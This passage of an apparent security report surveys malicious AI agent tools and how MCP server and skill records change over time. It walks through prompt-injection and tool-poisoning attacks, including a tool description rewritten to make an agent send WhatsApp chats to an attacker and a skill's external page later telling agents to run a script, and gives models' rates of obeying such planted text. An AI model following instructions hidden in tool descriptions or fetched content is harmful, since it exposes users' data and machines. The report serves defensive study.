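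The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours, and Cursor says that at most 5,000 users requested them. This figure is firmer than the install counts for the Paperclip skills because Cursor ran the marketplace and could tell who had requested the affected files. It is an upper limit on exposure, not a count of people the attacker took anything from. Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313 as malicious, and the later account added 2.1.312, so a user with 2.1.312 who relied on the first notice could have wrongly concluded that their copy was safe.

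Cursor removed the files, temporarily closed the whole extension marketplace, persuaded the attacker's hosting company to shut down the server and contacted affected users. These steps did not clean the infected computers, so Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough and published scripts that users had to run themselves. Shutting down the server probably did more than the scripts to protect users who missed the warning, because the programs left on their computers no longer had anything to connect to.

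### ClawHavoc: skills that were malicious from the start

The largest known group of malicious AI tools was malicious from first publication. In early February 2026 Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, or less than 8%.

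Most of the skills tricked users into installing malware themselves. The documentation looked professional and described a useful function, such as summarizing YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet, but its prerequisites section listed another program to install first. That program was the malware, so the skill itself contained none for a scanner to find. On Apple computers, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

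The six skills outside the main campaign were more varied. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, with a hidden function that gave an attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. One posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's settings file, where users keep their keys. Three sent users to a fake login program.

Koi counted listings, many of which were near-duplicates. The campaign included 28 skills with names based on "updater" and a similar number that imitated ClawHub's own name, often with a few random characters at the end. The 12% share therefore doesn't measure a user's chance of installing malware, because most people choose popular tools and Koi gives no install figures. Another security company, Bitdefender, reported that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. The two figures are compatible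 because the companies looked at different sets of skills while the marketplace was growing rapidly.

By May 2026 anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. Koi does not describe the rule in force in February, but any check in place did not stop the attackers from publishing hundreds of skills. With most of the names, such as "YouTube summarize" with a random ending, the attackers were not claiming to be a particular company, so an ownership check would have found no false claim.

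**Discovery and removal.** Koi found the skills by examining the entire catalogue. It started with an OpenClaw agent, whose owner, the researcher Oren Yomtov, then validated every finding. Koi sent ClawHub the full list. According to Unit 42, the skills from these early campaigns have since been removed from the marketplace or labelled as malicious.

Some of the fake updaters also scheduled a task on the user's computer that stayed in contact with the attacker after the user deleted the skill. Koi released a tool that checks installed skills against its list, but users have to hear about it and install it. The main server behind the malware was still active more than three months after the first public reports.

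### Malicious skills that passed ClawHub's scans

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, after the marketplace had added automated scans, and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

Two of the five skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for analysing financial markets, and used almost the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. One had received a "Pass" from ClawHub's audit and the other had no verdict. This miss is hard to excuse because more than 300 earlier skills had followed the same pattern. A third skill hid malware in a file so large that many scanners would skip it. The software company JFrog had described that skill publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

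The fourth skill drew agents into a scheme to profit from the launch of a cryptocurrency token. Agents that followed its instructions pooled their users' money in the operator's wallet, and the operator bought the token at the lowest price before allocating any to them.

The fifth, `money-radar`, falls between tools that are malicious from the start and tools that turn malicious later. It offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and to use the links on that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list, and so the advice every user received, at any time without releasing a new version for ClawHub to scan.

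Unit 42 does not describe the five skills as the result of a complete audit, so comparing them with the hundreds from February doesn't measure how much the scans reduced the problem. The five skills do show that a "Pass" did not rule out a known kind of attack.

### Fake cryptocurrency servers on GitHub

The most recent case involved two malicious MCP servers on GitHub, not in a tool registry. The security company Apiiro reported them on 26 November 2026. They posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster and offered to check a user's points, which traders on these exchanges earn towards free tokens. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the findings.

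A user had to copy the server's code from GitHub and add the server to an assistant such as Claude or Cursor. The malware started as soon as the assistant launched the server. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server fetched its main harmful program about 18 seconds after it started, before the assistant had called any tool, so a prompt asking the user to approve each tool call would have come too late. One part of the malware stole data, and another replaced copied cryptocurrency addresses with the attackers' own.

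GitHub required only an account to publish a project, so nobody checked whether the publishers had any connection with the exchanges. Users had to judge the projects by their apparent popularity and activity, and the attackers had faked both. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the operation's repositories and judged that 1,222 belonged to a group created in batches. A program had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code, so the projects looked constantly maintained. One of these repositories was the first result in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run on GitHub.

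These figures show how easily an attacker can imitate a long public record. Age is harder to fake than activity, but postmark-mcp was new and had few users, and it still passed for an established tool.

The attackers' 23 replacement addresses had received about $49,900, at November prices, since February. That is the best evidence of actual loss in any of these cases, but it doesn't measure what the MCP servers stole, because some of the money may not have come from victims and the servers were part of a wider operation. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) puts that operation at 36 live repositories, and other researchers had documented an earlier campaign that used the same stealing program. Apiiro published no count of victims.

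GitHub can delete a repository but not the copies that users have made. Deleting the copied server would not remove the program that replaces addresses, which is a separate file elsewhere on the disk. Package scanners had no chance to find the servers because users took the code straight from GitHub. Earlier malicious MCP servers, including one that imitated a tool for the Oura health tracker, had reached users as registry packages or with a separate program to launch them.

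### How the cases compare

| Case | Clean period | Harmful version available | What an ownership check would show | How the harm came to light | Effect of removal on installed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | About two days | About eight days | A real npm account with no link to Postmark | Monitoring software flagged a change in behaviour | None; users had to uninstall it |
| Paperclip look-alike skills | Six days on skills.sh | About three weeks | Genuine control of a look-alike organisation | Researchers ran a large batch of skills in a test environment | None; users had to delete them |
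| Claude Code extension | The genuine extension already had users | About 11 hours | Anthropic, correctly, but not the altered file | Cursor found it during a wider security incident | None directly; Cursor contacted users and supplied clean-up scripts |
| ClawHavoc skills | None reported | Varied | Control of a publishing account | Researchers examined the whole catalogue | None documented; some malware survived deletion of the skill |
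| Fake exchange servers | None reported | Unknown | Control of a GitHub account | Researchers tested the servers on an isolated machine | None; copies stay on users' machines |

The clean periods for postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills were far shorter than the months of preparation behind event-stream or XZ Utils. One reason may be that both attackers copied a working product and used a known name, so they did not have to build a reputation. A rule that treated tools less than a month old as suspicious would have flagged both, but it would not have helped with the Claude Code extension, which people had good reason to trust.

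The registries' routine checks before listing did not stop any of the five attacks. That is partly because the cases come from public reports, which rarely cover tools that a registry blocks at upload.

### Limits of the case reports

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Koi ends its article on postmark-mcp by describing its own product, and The Next Web notes that Zenity offers a tool for testing skills. Their basic findings are still credible, because Postmark and a public malware database confirmed the attack on Postmark's users, and Vercel and GitHub acted on Zenity's report within hours. The commercial interest matters more for claims about scale, such as Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations. Cursor, by contrast, had reason to understate the problem, because it was describing a failure of its own systems.

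Unit 42's account of ClawHavoc is weaker confirmation of Koi's report than an independent source would be, because Unit 42 lists Koi's software among its parent company's products. Better support comes from the security company Trend Micro, which separately found ClawHub skills that delivered the same Atomic Stealer malware.

The known cases are also not a random sample of malicious tools, so they can't establish how common malicious updates are. Counted by listing, far more tools were malicious from the start than turned malicious later, as Ohm and colleagues also found in their study of older packages. But tools that are malicious from the start are easier to find. A researcher can in principle catch them all by examining a catalogue once, as Koi tried to do, while catching a malicious update requires checking the right tool again after it changes.

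Only Koi's audit of ClawHub supports even a rough estimate of how common malicious tools are, because it covered every skill on the marketplace. Its 12% figure comes from one registry during a few weeks when a single campaign was flooding it, before ClawHub began scanning uploads. The figure can't be assumed to hold for npm, the official MCP Registry or ClawHub today.

Some kinds of malicious tool are also easier to detect than others. In every case above, the attacker left a package, skill, extension or repository on a user's machine or in a public store. None of the cases involved a remote MCP server whose operator changed its code. Such a change leaves researchers little to find, so the absence of remote servers from the list is weak evidence that they are safer.

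## Measurements of how often registered tools change

Several studies have counted how often registered AI tools change, but none measures how often a change is malicious. Two of the studies follow records in the official MCP Registry, and their results differ mostly because they counted different servers. One reports that half of its servers changed, and the other that three-quarters never did.

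### Half of the servers with several versions

Kraishan found that 8,900 of the 21,643 servers listed in the official registry in August 2026 had published more than one version of their record. The study compared the description, the package names and the addresses of any remote servers in each pair of consecutive versions (37,160 pairs). At least one of these had changed for 4,547 servers, or 51.1% of the 8,900.

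| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| New description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A server can appear in more than one row. Kraishan calls a change "silent" if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes, and 40.6% of the 8,900 servers had at least one silent change. Most of these changes are less sinister than the word suggests. Every new description counts as silent, and about 90% of the servers with silent changes had one. The registry limits descriptions to 100 characters, so a silent change may be only a corrected typo. The AI model relies on tool definitions rather than these descriptions, and the registry does not record tool definitions.

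The 370 servers that moved to another host matter more, because their registered names stayed the same while their addresses led to different machines. Kraishan does not call these moves malicious and expects that most were routine migrations. But the registry's data doesn't show whether a company changed its hosting provider or an attacker took over its account.

An operator can also change a remote server's code without changing its address, so the number of hostile changes could exceed the 370 moves. Not every move affected existing users, because an assistant with the old address in its settings keeps calling the old machine until a person or program updates them.

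A few servers publish new versions very often, and one had 1,159. When Kraishan counted at most 20 version changes per server, the share that had moved host changed by less than 0.05 percentage points, so these servers do not explain the result.

### Three-quarters unchanged over 89 days

Bharti used 120 saved copies of the same registry, made over 88.6 days between 30 April and 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers in that time, and 19,099 servers appeared in at least one copy. For each server, Bharti compared hashes of the whole record and of the description alone with those from the previous copy.

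Of the 18,748 servers observed across at least ten intervals between copies, 14,096 (75.2%) never changed. A small minority changed constantly, and the 5% of servers with the most changes accounted for 61% of all changes.

Bharti also followed all the servers present on a given date for 30 days, starting from different dates. On average, 11.9% of their records changed. Many of the 30-day periods overlapped, so the best guide to the uncertainty is the three periods that did not, in which 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3% of records changed. Only 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days. At these rates, a company with 30 typical registered servers could expect three or four records and about one description to change in a month.

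New servers changed most often. Among servers the study followed for ten weeks after they were listed, there were about 20 changes per 1,000 servers per day in the first week and about 7 in the tenth. The record of a newly listed tool is therefore likely to change sooner than that of an older one.

Some servers also disappeared from the registry and came back. The study recorded 778 returns, 43 with a different record and 12 with a different description. Most of the gaps look like temporary faults in copying or availability. A returning name could also belong to a new owner, but the data do not identify owners.

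Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial service that screens registry descriptions, and so has an interest in showing that old screening results expire. But the main findings hardly exaggerate the problem, since they show that most records stay the same for months. Bharti released the data and code behind the 30-day figure, and the paper's second version corrects five claims in the first.

### Reconciling the two results

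The 51.1% figure leaves out the 12,743 servers with only one published version and so no recorded change. If they are included, the 4,547 changed servers make up 21.0% of the registry, close to the 24.8% in the 89-day study.

| | Comparison of version records | Comparison of saved copies |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | 30 April to 28 July 2026 |
| What counts as a change | New description, package name or remote address | Any difference in the record |
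| Servers that changed | 4,547 | 4,652 |
| Share of servers with several versions | 51.1% | – |
| Share of all servers counted | 21.0% | 24.8% |
| Share with a new description | 15.0% | 6.9% within 89 days |

The remaining differences come from the periods and definitions. Kraishan covered eleven months, which allowed more time for changes, but counted fewer kinds of change. Kraishan compared only descriptions, packages and addresses, so a routine release that changes only the version number would count as a change for Bharti but not for Kraishan. The longer period and the narrower definition have opposite effects on the measured rate, so the close match between 21.0% and 24.8% is partly luck.

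Both studies tracked tool descriptions, so comparing those is fairer. The share of tools with a new description was roughly twice as high in the longer study, which is plausible given the extra months.

The studies also differ in how well they capture changes on a server's first day. Version records include every release, while saved copies, taken at most six times a day, can miss a version that the publisher replaces within hours. Among servers that changed, Kraishan found that the median time to the first change was zero days. This median excludes the nearly four-fifths of servers with no recorded change, so it does not mean that a typical tool changes on the day of its release.

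### Changes to tool definitions

To see how tool definitions change, researchers have to run each version of a server and request its tool list. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) did this in *SchemaCaps* for 604 releases of 39 packages, dating from January 2025 to September 2026. The packages were official reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party servers on npm.

The study found 1,197 cases in which an existing tool's input format changed between successive releases, and another 807 in which only the tool's title or description changed. Publishers also added 907 new tools. Tool definitions in these packages therefore changed often, although a single release that altered dozens of tools counted as dozens of cases.

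Of the 1,197 format changes, 580 left every old call valid, so no failed call would have alerted a user. In 412 of these 580, the tool began to accept input it had previously refused. For example, version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that can run commands on the user's computer, added an input that selects the shell. The shell is the program that interprets a command, so a user who had approved certain commands for one shell could not assume that they were equally safe in another.

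Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 changes added or widened an input with this kind of power, such as one that decides where data goes. Two of the researchers labelled 176 inputs separately and a third settled their 29 disagreements, so the labelling was careful but not independent of the team. The changes were also heavily concentrated, with two packages accounting for 62 of the 84 that an automatic first count flagged. The researchers call the study a pilot and do not present its results as a rate for all MCP servers.

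*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found similar kinds of change in the version histories of 515 servers, including rewritten descriptions, new optional inputs, and added, replaced or removed tools. A public record of how tool definitions change over time across all servers would be more useful. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset that links servers to their tools and to the projects that use them, lists versioned records of server capabilities as future work.

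### Changes in what a tool does

The same call can also have a different effect after a tool is updated. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared two ordinary releases of GitHub's MCP server. When a request to create a code repository gives only a name, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. The newer default is safer, but a user whose software goes back to version 1.3.0 could publish private work by accident. Microsoft's Azure server similarly changed its default for public network access.

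Some changes of this kind come with a new definition, but others do not. To look for them, Chen and colleagues sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers, then repeated the requests eleven times over eleven weeks. The servers' version numbers stayed the same throughout. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation:

- Three reported the weather or air quality, so their answers were supposed to change.
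- One recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers drifted further from the originals until, after 55 days, they differed as much as the study's measure allowed. The researchers did not find the cause.
- Three worded their error messages differently after the team reinstalled the servers. The installer had apparently fetched another version of a dependency, as it also did for the pinned servers that Corelight tested.

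The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven. They picked reputable servers that needed no password and tested only tools that read data, so the result doesn't cover tools that send email or move money. The method compares only responses, so it would have missed the hidden recipient in `postmark-mcp`, because that server returned its normal confirmation.

### Changes to skills

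Skills seem to change at least as readily as servers. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the histories of 7,959 skill files on GitHub and found that 40% had at least two versions. The true share is probably higher, because the team counted a file as unchanged if it could not download the repository in time. Most revisions (55%) changed a rule or procedure that the agent was supposed to follow. More than a third of the edits carried the signature of an AI agent or automated account, about the same share as for other edits in these repositories.

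*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 84,200 skills and also found that a small group accounted for most of the frequent changes. The study included only skills with more than three recorded edits, so its data can't show what share of all skills change. Edits meant to improve security rarely lowered the risk that a scanner reported, so a publisher's claim that an update improves security is weak evidence that the new version is safer.

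Both studies measured how often skills are edited on GitHub, not how often installed copies change. An edit reaches a user only when the user or their software fetches it.

### Weaknesses in servers' code

Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for weaknesses, using 31 text patterns that covered eight kinds of problem. The search flagged at least one high-severity problem in 11.1% of the servers.

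Pattern matching produces many false alarms, so Kraishan manually checked 294 reported problems and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Only 165 of the reports were correct, a share (called precision) of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.93 for dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands through a tool's inputs.

The study then multiplied the share of servers with each problem by the precision for that problem. For example, the scanner reported that 9.57% of servers accepted network connections without proper authentication. About 71% of the reports in the hand-checked sample were correct, so the corrected share is 6.83%. The other two high-severity problems that the scanner found were the forwarding of a caller's access token to another service (0.54% after correction) and command injection (0.18%). Few servers had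 more than one problem, so the shares can simply be added:

6.83% + 0.54% + 0.18% ≈ 7.6%

One person did all the labelling, and two of the 120 apparently clean files contained a real problem, so the corrected figure is still approximate. It also measures careless programming rather than dishonesty, since none of the eight categories covers a line that sends a copy of every email to the publisher. The code came from GitHub, but many users install from npm or PyPI, where a package can differ from its GitHub source. The malicious code in event-stream, for example, existed only on npm.

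**Tool poisoning.** The scanner found no server whose tool descriptions contained obvious instructions to mislead the model. Kraishan calculates from this that at most 0.03% of servers have such descriptions. That limit looks too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Applying the same formula to those 4,238 gives a limit of about 0.09%. Openly worded poisoning still appears to be rare in public code, but the scanner's patterns would miss disguised instructions and anything that a remote server sends without publishing it.

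Among the 6,699 servers that had both several versions and available code, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity report. The odds are the number of servers with such a report divided by the number without one. For example, if 8 in 100 servers without a silent change had a report, about 20 in 100 of those with a silent change would have one.

This link does not show that the changes introduced the weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that less disciplined developers both rewrite their listings more often and make more mistakes. Project size could also explain part of the link, since larger projects had more reports and the calculation does not adjust for size. The calculation also uses the scanner's uncorrected reports. A silent change is easy to detect and is a reason to review a server's code more closely, but the ratio does not estimate how many such changes were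 hostile.

### Popularity as a sign of safety

Users who can't read code often rely on stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of reported weaknesses. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity reports, at 7.5%, but the highest rate (18.6%) was in the second-least popular tenth, and the rates for the groups between them followed no clear order.

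Stars looked more useful when the study compared servers of the same size and age. The odds of a high-severity report were then about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for an otherwise identical server with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers had more reports, so much of this advantage disappears in practice. Stars, size, age and the other visible features together explained little of the difference in reports between servers. Recent maintenance and a declared licence made no reliable difference.

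Half of all servers have at most one star, so star counts give users little help with most choices.

Stars offer even less protection against a malicious publisher, who can fake them, as the people behind the fake cryptocurrency servers did. Genuine popularity also gives a thief or buyer a reason to take over a tool. Both event-stream and The Great Suspender had large followings when they changed hands. Popular tools may also change more often. Wang and colleagues found that repositories with revised skills had a median of 30 stars, compared with zero for the full collection they sampled from. However, they chose repositories partly by star count, which may explain some of the difference.

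### Listings that a stranger could take over

Someone else can gain control of a tool without any decision by its publisher. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, looked for ways this could happen in 67,057 entries from six registries, collected in June and July 2025, before the official registry launched. Four of the registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mostly linked to code on GitHub and did not keep checking who owned it.

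GitHub lets people reuse the name of a deleted account after 90 days. An attacker could register the name and create a repository with the same title as the old one, and the registry's link would then lead to the attacker's repository. Li and Gao found 212 listings exposed this way. Another 304 pointed to the former names of renamed accounts. GitHub redirects visitors from the old name to the new one, but the redirect ends if someone else claims the old name and recreates the repository.

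Together these are about 1% of the 52,539 entries in the four registries. The number of distinct servers may be smaller, since the registries overlap. The researchers checked whether each name was free but did not register any, so they counted opportunities for an attack rather than actual attacks.

Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens in set-up examples that publishers had posted on mcp.so, and five of the tokens still worked. The publishers seem to have misunderstood a template and pasted in their own credentials. Anyone who copied a working token might have been able to alter the publisher's code. When they repeated the search, Li and Gao found only one token, which had expired.

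Their search for suspicious tool descriptions found 18 servers, mostly demonstrations of attacks, which fits the later finding that overt poisoning is rare. Their scanner also flagged 833 servers as having code weaknesses, and 37 of the 41 flags they checked by hand were correct. That precision of about 0.90 is much higher than the 0.56 in Kraishan's study, which is one reason not to compare the two studies' rates of weakness directly.

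In an article for The Hacker News, OX Security reported on 15,465 remote servers from five registries. The servers shared 5,095 hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies a machine or service). About 117 of the hostnames (2.3%) no longer led anywhere. Another 0.45% used services that make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet, so those servers probably ran on someone's own computer.

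The six hostnames on expired domains were about 0.1% of the total. OX sells security products and wrote the article partly to promote its full report, but anyone can check whether a domain has expired, so this count is more dependable than a vendor's estimate of damage. The count does not measure how many assistants still call those six addresses, and other domains will have expired since it was made.

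### Why the rate of malicious updates remains unknown

To calculate how often updates are malicious, researchers would need a large set of updates, each correctly classified as malicious or harmless. The census has 37,160 version changes but doesn't show which, if any, were malicious. The known incidents have been classified, but nobody knows how many harmless updates to compare them with.

Automatic scanning alone can't close this gap. If ten of the 37,160 version changes were malicious, a scanner that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would report about 380 changes, about 370 of them harmless. Somebody would still have to examine all 380, and most real scanners make more mistakes than this.

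A small sample without any malicious updates would also be weak evidence that such updates are rare. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, if none of *n* tools turns malicious, researchers can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 3/*n*. To show that the yearly risk per tool is below 0.5%, they would have to follow 600 tools for a year, judge every update correctly and find no malicious ones. If Ameur and colleagues had checked their 39 packages for malicious updates and found none, they could have ruled out only a risk above about 8% over the study's 21 months.

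That approach works only for software that researchers can download. They could not count or judge the updates to a remote server.

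## Experiments with tools that change after approval

Researchers have no data on how often real updates turn malicious, but since 2025 they have run experiments in which they change their own tools after a user has approved them and record what happens. They have changed tool definitions, a web page that a skill relied on, and the packages that an MCP server depended on. They have also tested whether people can recognise a malicious server in a catalogue.

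### A description that changed on the second launch

Invariant Labs, an AI security company, published a warning about tool poisoning on 1 April 2025, according to *MCP Tool Poisoning Attacks* (2025). In the same month it demonstrated a malicious update to a tool's definition. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, describes an attack with these steps:

1. The user connects two servers to the coding assistant Cursor. One is a legitimate server for the messaging service WhatsApp. The other belongs to the attacker and offers a tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`.
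2. The user approves the fact tool, which has a harmless description.
3. The next time the attacker's server starts, it returns a different description for the same tool.
4. The new description instructs the agent to send the user's chat history to the attacker's phone number through the WhatsApp server.

The attacker's server didn't need access to WhatsApp because the agent could already use both that server and the WhatsApp server. A review of the WhatsApp server would have found nothing wrong, and a review of the fact tool's first description would have been out of date by the second launch.

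Cursor stored the user's approval but did not link it to the text the user had approved. According to PolicyLayer, the attack works on any client that stores approvals without checking whether tool definitions have changed.

The demonstration is more than a year and a half old, so it does not show how the current version of Cursor behaves. The protocol still lets each client decide whether to ask for approval again, so users cannot infer from a test of one client whether another will silently accept the new text.

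Investigators may also struggle to tell afterwards that a description changed. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* says the change happens inside the client and most of the records needed to detect it do not exist by default. A company could therefore have a log of the WhatsApp message but no copy of the text that caused the agent to send it.

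### How often models followed malicious text

Invariant's single demonstration showed that the attack was possible, but not how reliably it works. In *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), Song, Shen and colleagues tested five AI models widely used at the time. They put malicious instructions in three places and made 30 attempts per model for each place. In one test, a tool's description included an instruction to report a cryptocurrency's price as 10% lower than it was.

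| Place of the malicious instruction | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the tool that the user calls | 64% | 10% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Description that interferes with another server's tool | 52% | 0% (GPT-4o) | 90% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Outside content that the tool fetches | 81% | 53% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 93% (DeepSeek-V3) |

Invariant's attack corresponds to the second row. GPT-4o refused all 30 attempts of this kind but followed malicious instructions in fetched content 83% of the time, so a model that resists one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another.

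A failed attack did not always mean the model had recognised the danger. In the first row, the models refused only 8% of attempts, so about another 28% failed without a refusal. The researchers attribute the low success rate of attacks on Llama mainly to its difficulty using tools, which is poor protection because a model that used tools better would lose it.

Song and colleagues did not separately test descriptions that change after approval. They reasoned that once a changed description reaches the model, it works like any other poisoned description. That is reasonable for the model's part in the attack, but it leaves out whether the client would have blocked the new text or asked the user about it.

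Labs have since replaced all five models, so the percentages apply to 2025 and are not estimates for current assistants.

### AIR's skill with a changing web page

In June 2026 the security company AIR reported a test on real users in *The Story of Skills*, by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo. The test used a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which offered to interview users about their brand and then build them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR said the preparation took less than an hour. Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's file and its GitHub history in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*.

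The test had several stages, which The Hacker News describes:

1. AIR offered the skill to a public collection of 156 skills on GitHub. The collection had about 36,000 stars, and its maintainers accepted the skill after a few days. Anyone who found the skill there would see the collection's stars, although AIR's skill had not earned them.
2. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
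3. The skill told the agent to set up the Stitch software by following documentation at an outside address. AIR controlled that address, but at first it led to Google's genuine documentation.
4. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script.
5. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

The skill's own files did not need to change between the third and fourth stages, so a user who hashed the folder before and after the attack, or compared the installed skill with the reviewed one, would have found no difference.

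Hoppe found no malicious code in the file. Its set-up instructions were like those an honest author might write for new software, except that the address did not belong to Google. A reviewer could have noticed this at the start, but only by knowing or looking up the right address.

AIR says that every scanner it tried rated the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) is a public record of one such verdict, from a 23 April audit of a skill with the same name and outside address. That skill may be AIR's listing or a copy of it. The scanner detected that the skill would send the agent to an outside page for installation instructions, but it misidentified the page as the vendor's own and classified this as a standard set-up procedure.

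Part of this scanner's mistake was failing to check who owned the domain behind the risky link it had found, which it could have done before AIR changed anything. Scanning the page itself at that point would not have helped much, since the page still led to the genuine documentation. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch outside content are risky because the content can change after a review.

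Other tests have found skill scanners unreliable. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings. The article attributes this disagreement to the scanners' inability to check external links and later changes. The scanners must also differ in what they classify as dangerous in the files they do check, because a shared blind spot alone should tend to make them miss the same things.

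### How AIR counted 26,000 agents

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them from the email addresses that the script sent back. This count is better evidence than the install counters for the Paperclip skills, because an address could arrive only after an agent had followed the changed page and run the script. The count excludes people who installed the skill but never used it after the change.

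The figure still has several weaknesses. If AIR counted every message, a person who used the skill five times could appear as five agents. Counting each address once would bring the figure closer to the number of people. Some of the runs could also have been automated tests by security companies. Nobody can calculate how often the attack failed without knowing how many agents opened the changed page but did not run the script.

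No outside party has confirmed the count. Hoppe could check the skill's file and its acceptance on GitHub, which supports AIR's account of the method but not of the scale. AIR also had a commercial reason to report a large number. Its report ended by promoting its own managed marketplace for skills. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes the company's product, a firewall that evaluates skills, plugins and MCP servers.

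AIR has also started describing the result in stronger terms than the test supports. In *Plugin4Shell*, from September 2026, the company writes that it "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The script collected an email address. An attacker who can run one script could probably run a more harmful one, but the damage would depend on each agent's permissions, which the test did not measure.

The same article gives a larger figure for a later project, SkillJacking. AIR says 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. "Affecting" could mean only that those agents had one of the skills installed, not that they ran AIR's script.

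The design also makes it hard to say why people installed the first skill. AIR used a popular collection, borrowed stars, clean scans and a paid advertisement at once. To measure the stars' effect, it would have needed a comparable group of people who saw the same skill without them.

**Ethical limits.** The people in AIR's test thought they were installing a design tool. AIR ran a script on their machines and collected their personal data, possibly including work addresses their employers would not have wanted to share. AIR deliberately kept the harm small, and it could not have measured whether people would fall for the attack if it had warned them. But a smaller test could have shown the same weakness without involving thousands of strangers.

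The risk continued after the test. Hoppe found the skill's file still public on GitHub on 23 September, three months after AIR published its results. Anyone who installs it depends on AIR to keep the outside page harmless and to keep paying for the domain. If the registration lapsed, someone else could buy the domain and carry out the attack that AIR simulated.

### A pinned server with changing dependencies

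AIR changed its page deliberately, but in a test that the security company Corelight reported in November 2026, software changed without anyone attacking it. James Lagermann, a director at Corelight, examined MCP servers on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. According to Zorz, the servers connected over 1,600 times in one week to 11 management systems, including one that ran the firewall. A malicious package in one of the servers would have had the same access.

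The settings fixed each server to an exact release or an exact state of its source code. Yet one server went through 15 sets of dependencies in five weeks while its own version number stayed the same. The 23 packages that changed included a cryptography library, a library for handling login tokens and the standard software kit for building MCP servers.

The cause was how `uvx`, the launcher for Python packages, built the server. A Python package usually declares its dependencies loosely, for example as version 2 or later of some library. When `uvx` built a new copy, it looked up the packages that satisfied those declarations that day. The developers of one community server had supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, but `uvx` did not use it. The user had fixed the version of one package, but the versions of its dependencies, about 60 packages, could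 still change.

The launcher usually reused a stored copy, but the store held 19 separate builds of the same release. If those builds were spread evenly over the five weeks, a new one appeared about every 44 hours.

That interval allows a rough estimate of exposure. Suppose a thief publishes a malicious version of one of the dependencies, the server's declaration accepts it, and the package registry removes it after six hours. If the timing of the builds has nothing to do with the attack, the chance that this workstation makes a new build during those six hours is:

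6 ÷ 44 ≈ 0.14, or about 14%

The chance of infection rises to about 55% if the malicious version stays up for a day. One workstation would often escape a short attack, but a six-hour attack would infect about 140 of a thousand similar workstations. Users who start their assistants less often would have a lower risk.

Corelight did not report that any of the 23 changed packages was malicious, and some of the new versions may have fixed security problems. The test shows that code can reach a pinned server without the user deciding to accept it, but it did not measure how often such code is harmful.

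Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch fresh copies of dependencies. These 23 were not equally exposed, because a server that may fetch packages at each launch can change overnight, while one that fetches them only when someone installs it can stay unchanged for months. The 35 servers were not a random sample, so the share of about two-thirds may not hold for MCP servers in general.

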